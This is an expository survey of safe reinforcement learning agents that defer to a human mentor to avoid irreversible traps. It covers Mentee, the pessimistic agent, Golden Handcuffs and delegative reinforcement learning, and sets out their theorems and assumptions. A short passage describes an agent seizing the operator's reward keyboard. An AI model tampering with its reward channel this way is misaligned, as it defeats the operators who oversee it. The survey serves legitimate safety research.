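# Whether safety guarantees that depend on a human mentor can hold for superhuman agents

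## Why a learning agent may need a mentor

In the theory of safe reinforcement learning, a mentor is a trusted human or existing program that chooses an action whenever a learning agent hands over control. Several theorems published since 2019 show that an agent with such a mentor can learn to perform well in an unknown environment while avoiding some or all of the irreparable mistakes that trial and error would bring. The performance theorems guarantee that the agent will do at least roughly as well as the mentor. They don't limit how much better it can do, and some of their authors expect it to do much better. If the safety comes from the mentor, it's unclear how much of it remains once the agent is far more capable than the mentor.

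### Learning to run a chemical plant

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. For example, an agent might run a chemical plant by setting the valves, heaters and pumps once a minute. Each setting is an action. The environment is the plant, plus anything else that affects what the agent receives next. After each action, the environment returns an observation (temperatures, pressures, flow rates) and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the plant is making plenty of good product. The history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history.

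The value of a policy from a given history is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. A reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and multiplying the sum by 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 230 steps ahead carry less than a tenth of the total weight. For an agent that acts once a minute, 230 steps take under four hours, so a fault that takes a week to develop would barely affect the value.

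The agent doesn't start out knowing how the plant works. A Bayesian agent begins with a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from the history of actions, and gives each one a prior weight. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the world-model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose that two world-models agree about everything below a reactor temperature of 200 degrees. Above 200, one predicts a better yield and the other a runaway reaction. Months of operation at 180 degrees don't change the ratio of their weights, because both models gave the same probability to every reading. Only data from above 200 degrees could show which model is right, and the agent can't collect that data without risking the reactor.

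### Traps

A trap is a state from which no later action leads back to good outcomes, such as a wrecked reactor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions, a and b. In one environment, a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. Before its first move the agent has no data, so it picks b with the same probability p in both environments. It therefore falls into the trap with probability at least p in the first environment and at least 1 − p in the second, and one of those numbers is at least a half. In that environment, the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy, grows in proportion to time, whatever algorithm it uses. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls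 this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most of learning theory sets aside the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some theorems require that every state be reachable from every other. Some assume the agent is reset to a safe starting point after each episode, and others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. Kosoy points out that episodic learning algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

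Such assumptions are fine for a board game. For the plant, designers could train the agent in a simulator, but that works only as far as the simulator matches the plant. Where it doesn't, the agent needs knowledge that it didn't get by trial and error. Designers can write that knowledge down in advance or let the agent ask someone who has it. Kosoy finds asking more attractive, because what people know about avoiding disaster is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

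### An agent that must try everything

An agent held to a weaker standard might not need a mentor. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges to the best value available from its current history. (An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.) This standard is very lenient in one respect, because it ignores opportunities the agent has already destroyed. An agent that has blown up a reactor can still meet it, since no other policy could do better after the explosion.

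Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent meeting even this standard will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that the agent never reaches a position from which near-maximal rewards continue forever.

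The proof relies on a "Try Everything" lemma. Take any procedure that a program could specify, such as shutting off the coolant for forty minutes at full heat, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as the start of the night shift. Suppose that the agent carries out the procedure in that situation nine times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real plant until the tenth attempt and then pay maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must cover it. But the agent never makes the tenth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart and acts the same way in both. At the start of every night shift in the second environment, it passes up the chance to secure maximal reward forever, and by No Heaven the rewards it gets instead stay short of maximal by a margin that doesn't vanish. It therefore isn't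 asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must make the tenth attempt and, by the same reasoning, every later one.

If the procedure destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, that is about 37 per cent after a thousand attempts and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring, recognisable situation gives it any fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because they argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power first. Permanently locking the plant's controls would probably incapacitate an agent in this sense.

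The theorem doesn't specify when the fatal experiment will happen, and an agent could run the plant for decades first. It also applies only to agents that refuse to rule out any computable environment. A chemical engineer sees no need to check a tenth time whether a closed coolant valve leads to some enormous benefit. An agent with firm enough prior beliefs needn't check either, though it gives up the guarantee of optimality in every environment.

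AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward over all computable world-models, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified case with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 0.5 that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the date never comes has risen to 102/103 and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the first action.

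AIXI's way of choosing actions seems sensible, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. Without a mentor, an AIXI agent with a bad prior may be confident that a dangerous action is safe.

### Mentee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an alternative agent, called Mentee, that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee defers with some probability, and the mentor then picks the action. Otherwise, Mentee follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. In addition to its world-models, it keeps a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. The probability of deferring depends on expected information gain, which is how far Mentee's beliefs would shift, on average, if it followed the mentor for a stretch of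 steps.

Two theorems show that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's policy from the same history. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information, whereas an agent that kept deferring at a steady rate would gain an infinite amount. The second holds because once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it accurately estimates the value of both policies and would switch if its own were worse. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, and that its discounting keeps its effective planning horizon bounded.

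Mentee matches its mentor while deferring less and less, which is harder than matching it by always deferring. Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps, where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents and more than the mentor, and it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. The mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random among the safe cells, so the comparison with the other learners, which explored until they fell into traps, is more telling.

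Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, so the mentor must be skilled at the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. The guarantee also covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise poorly and enter a trap while maximising reward. The performance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who starts from whatever state Mentee has reached. If Mentee wrecks the plant, the theorem can still hold, since the mentor could earn no reward from the wreck either. Plaut and colleagues class the theorem with other results that don't count past errors. Later agents that defer to a mentor try to close these gaps. Some are cautious even when acting alone, and others are compared with a mentor who started from the same undamaged plant.

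### The people around the agent

Three human roles appear in these designs. The mentor chooses actions, like the plant's shift engineer, who takes the controls when the agent defers. An overseer judges the agent's proposals, like a safety inspector who watches the settings it proposes and can block them. The operator sets the task and enters the reward, like a manager who types in a score at the end of each shift. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, explicitly separate the operator from the mentor. The operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, reads the agent's text and types back replies and rewards, while the mentor picks the actions in exploratory episodes.

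One person could fill all three roles, but they call for different abilities. An overseer has to recognise every catastrophic action the agent might propose, while a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, only has to know a safe one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions and still be very unlikely to perform it, because it is complicated. For example, an engineer who couldn't explain why a certain twelve-step valve sequence ruptures a pipe will probably never perform it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer an overseer when one can spot danger as it arises, because a veto disturbs a successful agent less. But an overseer's ability to spot danger will probably fail as the agent's plans grow harder to follow, and this seems the best reason to think that a mentor could stay useful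 for longer.

The operator brings a separate danger. If the reward is the number the operator types at a keyboard, an agent with a good enough world-model may find that it gets more reward by taking over the keyboard than by running the plant. It would have this incentive even if its mentor were faultless.

### What "superhuman" could mean

When a safety guarantee depends on a mentor, it is natural to call an agent superhuman if it achieves more than that mentor would from the same history. It could do so in quite different ways.

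The agent might only choose better among familiar actions. For example, if engineers run a reactor at 175 or 180 degrees more or less by habit, the agent could work out which setting suits each batch. Cohen and Hutter prove this for a toy case in which the mentor flips a coin between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of a half. Their agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

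The agent might also combine familiar actions into new plans, such as a month-long production schedule in which every step is routine but nobody has thought of the order. Much of the optimism in this literature seems to rest on inference and planning of this kind. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter speculate that their agent's reward would be "vastly superhuman", because it would learn everything that can be learned from the sorts of observations people routinely make, which no human comes close to doing. Given enough relevant data on cancer, they suggest, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor were no good at studying cancer. Cohen and Hutter, whose agent is deliberately cautious, expect it to exceed a human mentor only modestly. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what those people have seen.

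Finally, an agent might take actions that no human would take, like opening two valves that no engineer would open together. Mentor-based safety is hard to reconcile with this kind of superhuman performance. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the mechanism that blocks novel disasters can also block outcomes that require performance beyond that of all their agent's mentors.

The boundary between new plans and new actions isn't sharp. Policies depend on the whole history, so an ordinary valve setting may be one that no engineer would choose after a particular week of operation.

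### The argument against mentor-based safety

With these distinctions in place, the worry about superhuman agents can take the form of a short argument:

1. The agent's safety comes from the mentor: it avoids traps because the mentor avoids them.
2. The mentor's competence is bounded.
3. A superhuman agent acts beyond that bound.
4. **Thus:** beyond that bound, the agent's safety lapses.

The argument depends heavily on what "competence" means in the second premise. An engineer who could never match the agent's yields may still know how to shut the plant down safely, so the conclusion doesn't follow if the agent has outgrown only the engineer's skill at production. It may follow if the agent's earlier actions have left the plant in a condition where the engineer no longer knows how to shut it down safely. The third premise may not hold either, since an agent that merely chooses better among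 familiar settings may never take the plant outside the conditions the engineer understands.

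## Bayesian agents that defer when they are unsure

The argument against mentor-based safety assumes that the agent avoids traps because its mentor avoids them. This is true of Mentee, which has no caution when it acts without the mentor. Two later agents are cautious even when acting alone. Cohen and Hutter designed a "pessimistic" agent in 2020, and in April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler successor, the Golden Handcuffs agent. Both avoid being the first to try something new and leave that to a mentor.

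### Planning for the worst plausible case

A simple way for the agent to be cautious is to take only actions that it has seen the mentor take from the current state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, though, the exact state rarely recurs, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. No two nights at the plant have the same temperatures, feedstock and valve wear, so the agent has to work out which differences matter.

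The pessimistic agent does this with its world-models. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic it is. At each step the agent ranks the world-models by their current weight and collects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It then calculates the value of each policy under every world-model in this top set and keeps the lowest figure, which is the policy's pessimistic value. When it acts alone, the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value:

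max over policies π of [ min over world-models ν in the top set of V(π, ν) ]

The two world-models disagree about what happens above 200 degrees. Suppose the better-yield model has a weight of 0.96 and the runaway model 0.04. Suppose also that staying at 180 degrees has a value of 0.7 under both, and that going above 200 has a value of 0.9 if the yield improves and 0 if the reaction runs away. An agent that maximises expected value gets 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 for the hotter plan, so it raises the temperature. At β = 0.95 the pessimistic agent does the same, because the top set contains only the better-yield model. At β = 0.97 the top set includes both models, the hotter plan's pessimistic value drops to 0, and the agent stays at 180 degrees.

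So a hypothesis about disaster counts either fully or not at all, depending on which side of the cut it falls. The cut is there because an agent with a large enough set of world-models has one for almost any disaster, and if it considered them all, no plan would look acceptable. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### When the pessimistic agent defers

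Left alone, a pessimist would explore very little, so the agent needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. Like Mentee, it keeps hypotheses about the mentor's policy, and it updates their weights on the steps where the mentor acts. The decision to defer then takes four steps:

1. The agent draws one world-model and one mentor hypothesis at random, each with a probability equal to its current weight. It calculates the value X that the mentor would achieve if both were true.
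2. It calculates Y, the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.7, the agent defers when Z is below 0.1, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The agent defers more often when the mentor might gain more over the agent's own plan. Cohen and Hutter adapted this rule from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

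In the zero condition, Y is 0, which means that every available plan earns nothing under at least one world-model in the top set. The agent is then certain to defer, and the safety theorem depends on this certainty.

### Why it catches up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent, like Mentee, does at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. This isn't obvious, because pessimism could conceivably lead an agent to undervalue a good plan forever.

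The proof starts with a lemma that every world-model in the top set eventually predicts almost correctly what will happen under the policy the agent actually follows. This is because a world-model that keeps making bad predictions loses its weight and drops out of the set. The remaining world-models can still disagree about what would happen if the agent did things it never does, which might include running the plant the way the mentor does.

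Suppose the mentor's policy stays better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. At each of those steps, the chance that X exceeds Y + Z is at least some fixed positive minimum. The agent therefore keeps deferring and seeing the results of the mentor's next action, until the whole top set predicts those results well. If the mentor's advantage came from that one action, the pessimistic values would already reflect it and the agent would have adopted the action, so the advantage must come later. The mentor is then still ahead one step later, and the same reasoning shows that the advantage must come at least two steps later, then three, and so on for any number k. But rewards k steps away are weighted by only γ^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so a fixed advantage can't be postponed indefinitely. The mentor's policy therefore can't stay better by a fixed margin at infinitely many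 steps.

The argument doesn't establish how quickly the agent catches up, so it might take a very long time. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, and they pointed out that traps rule out regret bounds against the best possible policy.

### The precedent theorem

The safety theorem is about events. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the history so far, including the latest action, is in the set. For example, E could be "the vent valve has just opened with the reactor above 200 degrees". It could also be "the latest action makes an explosion likely within a week", although recognising that event requires a good model of the plant.

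For any event that meets a condition on computing time described below, Cohen and Hutter prove that with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ))

the agent, when acting alone, never makes E happen for the first time. This covers its whole lifetime. Either the mentor takes the action that first brings E about, or E never happens. Here μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, so does the bound.

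The proof uses an imaginary world-model, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment until E happens. From then on, it predicts a reward of 0 forever. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by the prior weight of μ, so the denominator c_E·w(μ) is just the prior weight of μ_E. The rest goes as follows:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Updating therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, however long the agent runs.
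2. A run of misleading observations can lower the weight of μ, but probably not by much. The chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. This is Doob's inequality, and the intuition is that nobody can expect to profit from a series of fair bets.
3. With at least the stated probability, then, the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β until E happens. The world-models in the top set have a combined weight of more than β, so μ_E must be one of them.
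4. With μ_E in the top set, any plan that starts by triggering E has a pessimistic value of 0. If another plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses the action.

Nobody has to define E or even know that it is dangerous. For example, E could be the twelve-step valve sequence that ruptures a pipe for reasons no engineer can explain. The agent has a world-model in which completing that sequence ends all reward, because it has one like this for every event it could recognise with little enough computation. It is just as wary of harmless new events, which limits what it can achieve.

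The protection ends once the mentor sets a precedent. If the mentor performs the valve sequence and the reward stays positive, μ_E has made a false prediction, its weight falls to zero, and the agent may repeat the sequence. The agent could therefore come to copy anything the mentor does, including a mistake that happened to have no bad consequences.

Cohen and Hutter draw two further results from the theorem. First, if a program can work out with little computation which actions the mentor would never take, then taking one counts as an event under the theorem, and the probability that the agent ever does so goes to 0 as β approaches 1. Second, with the same probability as in the theorem, an unprecedented event is useless to the agent as a means to something else. All the agent's pessimistic values are 0 after the event, so it can't plan to cause the event now and benefit later.

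The condition on computing time ensures that μ_E is among the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter give the agent every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. A program for μ_E must simulate the plant and check at each step whether E has happened, all within that limit. If the limit is polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps), the theorem covers every event that a polynomial-time program can recognise.

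### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected value. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it sticks to what it knows. It believes that anything new might bring a reward of −L, and that it could gain only a little because its current rewards are already close to 1.

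The range of actual rewards matters only relative to the range the agent believes possible. Setting L to 99 is equivalent to letting the agent believe rewards could be anywhere between 0 and 1 but only ever giving it rewards between 0.99 and 1.

In the reactor example, suppose L is 99 and the runaway model predicts a reward of −99 forever after the reaction runs away. With the weights at 0.96 and 0.04, the hotter plan has an expected value of 0.864 − 3.96, or about −3.1, compared with 0.7 for staying at 180 degrees. The agent would turn up the heat only if the probability of a runaway fell below about 0.2 per cent. Every world-model counts in proportion to its weight, so there is no cut-off like the one β sets.

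A mentor can take control in two ways, the first of which is a safety trigger. Before acting alone, the agent calculates the highest expected value that any policy could achieve from the current history. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes the step instead. Real rewards are never negative, so the value can fall that low only if every plan carries a serious risk of disaster. With L at 99, a 2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough, because even if everything else goes perfectly, the expected value is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1.

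The agent also defers by chance. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random and hands over control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. These handovers, or rollouts, become rarer and slowly get longer. They have to last about as long as the agent's planning horizon because a good strategy may pay off late. For example, an engineer who stops production to clean a heat exchanger looks worse than the agent for several hours. The rollouts follow a fixed schedule whether or not the agent has anything left to learn, whereas the pessimistic agent defers mostly when the mentor might do better.

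The Golden Handcuffs agent can have several mentors, either people or trusted programs. The performance theorem compares the agent at each step with the best mentor, ignoring mentors that the agent almost never picks. The shortfall is the value of the best mentor's policy from the current history minus the value of the agent's, or zero if the agent is ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over the first T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3)·log T. So for any ε above zero, the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε).

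They describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best mentor, but strictly the bounds are on the sum of squared shortfalls and the number of bad steps. The sum of the shortfalls themselves could grow faster, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to roughly T^(5/6), so the average shortfall per step still goes to zero. Traps don't rule out this kind of bound because, as with Mentee, the comparison starts from whatever state the agent has reached.

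The proof relies on the rollouts to keep giving the agent data about each mentor, so that its estimates of what the mentors would earn become accurate. By definition, the optimising policy has at least as high an estimated value as any mentor's policy, so once the estimates are accurate, the agent can't do much worse than the mentors except while a mentor is in control.

The safety trigger also becomes rare. Over an unlimited lifetime, the expected number of steps on which it fires is at most L/(1 − γ)·ln(1/w(μ)). Each time the agent expects negative rewards soon and they don't come, the world-models that predicted them lose weight, and the prior weight of the true environment, w(μ), limits how often this happens. Ebtekar and Cohen have to use predictions about the near future because an agent's confidence that rewards will never be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function,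 while its confidence about the next few hundred steps typically grows much sooner.

### Measuring novelty

The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem needs a definition of novelty, and Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced. Suppose a machine reads a record from beginning to end, can't look ahead, and has to stop immediately after a particular symbol. The stopping complexity of the record up to that point is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine stop exactly there. Andreev, Posobin and Shen study a version of stopping complexity in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017).

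In the plant example, the history is the plant's record, and a moment's stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the record and stops at that moment. If the reactor has just passed 200 degrees for the first time, "stop when the temperature first exceeds 200" is enough, and that program is very short. A routine minute in the third year has no such distinguishing feature, so the shortest program may be one that counts to step 1,412,907, which takes more bits because it must contain the number. Low stopping complexity therefore means that something simple distinguishes the moment from all earlier ones. Every moment early in the agent's life has low stopping complexity, because "stop after step 3" is a short program, so the agent starts out by deferring.

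The complexity of an event, K(E), is the length in bits of the shortest program that decides, for any finite history, whether E holds. If no program can do this, K(E) is infinite. Running the shortest program after each new entry and stopping at the first "yes" identifies the first occurrence of E, so the stopping complexity at that moment is at most K(E) plus a constant.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C, the same for every event and every history, such that if

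L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required.

The proof again relies on the possibility that reward collapses when E happens. Any world-model that fits the history so far can be altered by attaching a program that reads the history as it grows and is set to halt at some point. The altered model behaves like the original until the program halts, after which every reward is −L. If the program halts only now, the altered model fits the past as well as the original. Its prior weight is lower, but only by a factor of about 2 to the power of the program's length. So when a short program halts at the present moment, the agent must give at least a small fixed probability to every reward being −L from now on. If L is large enough to offset that small probability, the expected value drops to −1 or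 below.

The same calculation rules out actions that would trigger E. The optimising policy is in control only when its best action has a value above −1. An action that triggered E for the first time would have a value of −1 or less, so the agent doesn't choose it.

An unprecedented event, such as a new pattern of alarms, can also come from outside the agent. If the pattern is simple enough relative to L, the safety trigger fires and a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor can then take any precaution, up to shutting the agent down.

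A single precedent may not end the protection. "The fifth time that E happens" takes only slightly more bits to describe than "the first time". In general, the optimising policy can trigger the nth occurrence of E only if n·log²(n + 1) is greater than L·2^(−K(E)−C). If the designers set L well above the minimum, mentors have to cause E several times before the agent can. Cohen and Hutter's theorem can also cover a second or third occurrence, but each counts as a separate event with its own constant.

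### What the newer design improves

The Golden Handcuffs agent is simpler than the 2020 agent because it needs no top set, worst-case planning or hypotheses about the mentor's policy. Its performance theorem covers several mentors and gives a rate of convergence, whereas the 2020 result holds only in the limit.

The newer proof's safety guarantee is also stronger. The pessimistic agent's protection depends on one world-model, μ_E, keeping enough weight. The more complex the true environment is, the smaller its prior weight tends to be, and the closer β must be to 1 for the same protection. Misleading observations also always have some chance of pushing μ_E out of the top set. In the newer proof, every world-model that fits the data has a version that ends in disaster, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which world-model is true or how its weight has changed. The required L depends on the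 complexity of the event, not the environment, and the result holds with certainty.

The newer agent is no easier to build. No computer could run it as defined, because its prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, including programs that may never finish a calculation. Ebtekar and Cohen say the algorithm would still be very slow if the prior were restricted, as in the 2020 paper, to protect against quickly recognisable events.

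### What the theorems assume

Both papers assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment. This assumption is mild if the set of models is broad enough, and Cohen and Hutter call it innocuous for the set of all environments that a program can simulate, in a loose sense. But a set small enough for a real computer could easily leave out the true environment. The pessimistic agent would then lose both its safety and performance guarantees, since μ_E is a modified copy of the true environment. The Golden Handcuffs safety proof requires only that the prior be broad enough to include the disaster versions and give the observed history some probability. It doesn't use the true environment's weight.

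The performance theorems also require someone to keep the real rewards above a floor, which is a small positive number for the pessimistic agent and 0 for Golden Handcuffs. Neither safety proof requires this.

The requirement of unlimited computation is harder to relax. Neither paper reports an experiment. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent work suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate the kind of inference their agent uses, and they hope existing machine learning techniques could be adapted. But an approximation might not keep the protection, which comes from very small weights on strange world-models, such as one in which a particular valve sequence ends all reward forever. Training an approximation to predict well would not obviously preserve those weights, because these world-models make exactly the same predictions as simpler ones until the event happens.

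The event must also be simple enough, and it's hard to know whether a real catastrophe is. The program that recognises E takes only actions, observations and rewards as input. A very short program can check whether the pressure reading has dropped to zero, but one that checks whether the latest action will rupture a pipe next month would probably have to model much of the plant's physics. The designers don't have to write this program, but to set β or L high enough to cover it, they have to estimate the complexity of a disaster nobody may have thought of.

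Finally, both theorems show only that the agent won't be the first to cause E. To conclude that E never happens, one must also assume that the mentors never cause it. The theorems don't require the mentors to be as capable as the agent. Cohen and Hutter write that the mentor provides a lower bound on the agent's capability, while the robustness comes from pessimism. But the mentors have to avoid E no matter what happened before they took control, and the optimising policy will have produced much of that history. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and leave open how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event under those conditions.

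## Agents that delegate in finite and online learning problems

The pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs theorems cover almost any environment that a program could simulate, but they require computation that nobody can carry out. Other researchers have proved explicit regret bounds for narrower problems. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning handles a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues use a measure of how similar two situations are instead of Bayesian inference. The two approaches require quite different things of the mentor, and only Kosoy's lets the agent become better than the mentor.

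### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. To fit this model, the plant would need a finite list of states, such as every combination of rounded temperatures, pressures and valve positions. The agent knows the reward in each state, but not how actions change the state or how the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") behaves. Each of its N hypotheses describes both, and all start with equal weight.

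When the agent defers, the mentor picks from the same list of actions as the agent, and the agent sees the action and the state that follows. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an informal explanation of Kosoy's work, compares this to a person and a program taking turns at one keyboard. This setup fits a control room well, since the engineer and the agent change the same settings, but it doesn't fit a kitchen where a person and a robot cook side by side, because moving a human arm and moving a robot arm are different actions.

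### What the mentor must do

The mentor must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane. In every state:

1. the mentor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still achievable;
2. the mentor takes some long-term optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

Long-run value means value in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so temporary losses don't count. An engineer can stop production for a day to clean a heat exchanger and still meet the first condition, but not permanently cut the plant's best possible output by 1 per cent, because the regret from that loss grows in proportion to time. "Trap" therefore includes small permanent losses as well as disasters such as explosions. The first condition seems hard for a real person to meet, although Kosoy calls the assumptions relatively mild.

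The second condition is much easier to meet. If all ten possible actions are safe, a mentor who picks among them at random is ε-sane for any ε below a tenth.

Both conditions must hold under all N hypotheses, including the false ones. The designers thus build in trust by giving the agent no hypothesis under which its mentor would enter a trap. The conditions also cover every state, including any that only the agent's actions would bring about.

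Outside the 2019 paper, Kosoy broadens the first condition to require that the mentor also stay out of corrupt states. In these states, something has compromised the mentor or the agent's input channel, so the agent can no longer rely on its rewards or the mentor's advice. The paper's model has no corrupt states because its rewards are a fixed function of the state and its mentor follows the same policy forever.

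### The test for deferring

Kosoy's algorithm is a form of posterior sampling, which is another name for Thompson sampling. It divides time into episodes of T steps, without any reset between them, and works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights. It adopts a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis and consists of actions the mentor would sometimes take.
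2. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the mentor might take the action in this state under every one of them, the agent goes ahead. If there is even one under which the mentor would never take it, the agent defers.
3. After each step, the agent updates the weights and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the episode on any actions that pass the check, and defers when there are none.

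As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, any action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, and is therefore safe by the first condition.

Kosoy clarifies in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that the agent keeps to actions it is fairly confident the mentor could take in the current state. So it can act alone in a state where it has never watched the mentor, as long as its hypotheses agree about what the mentor might do there.

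Suppose that two hypotheses remain, with equal weight. Under the first, the engineer opens a bypass valve in the current state 10 per cent of the time. Under the second, the engineer never opens it. The agent prefers to open the valve, so it defers to the engineer. If the engineer opens it, the second hypothesis is ruled out and the agent can open the valve itself from then on. Each time the engineer leaves it closed, the odds on the first hypothesis fall by a tenth. After 44 deferrals in which the engineer leaves the valve closed, the first hypothesis has a weight below 1 per cent, and with η at 1 per cent the agent discards it.

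The proof generalises this example. The agent defers only when its surviving hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do, and every surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least η. Each time the agent defers and watches the mentor, it therefore gains, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent starts with only ln N of uncertainty, so the expected number of deferrals is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

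One weakness of the test is that any positive probability counts as approval. A real engineer has a small chance of turning almost any valve by mistake. If the hypotheses include such slips, the first condition fails. If they don't, a single slip while the agent is deferring contradicts every hypothesis. Kosoy has generalised the set-up to give the mentor a small probability of losing long-term value, which would help.

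### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy from the starting state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If γ is close enough to 1, the regret is less than

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t reflects how harmful a recoverable mistake can be, averaged over the hypotheses. As γ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead, the regret goes to zero.

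To get this rate, the designers have to balance several risks. Raising the threshold η makes the agent defer less but also makes it more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Lengthening the episodes keeps it from changing plans too often but commits it to a mistaken hypothesis for longer. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the best compromise lowers η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and lengthens the episodes in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The designers must therefore fix the parameters for a particular discount factor in advance.

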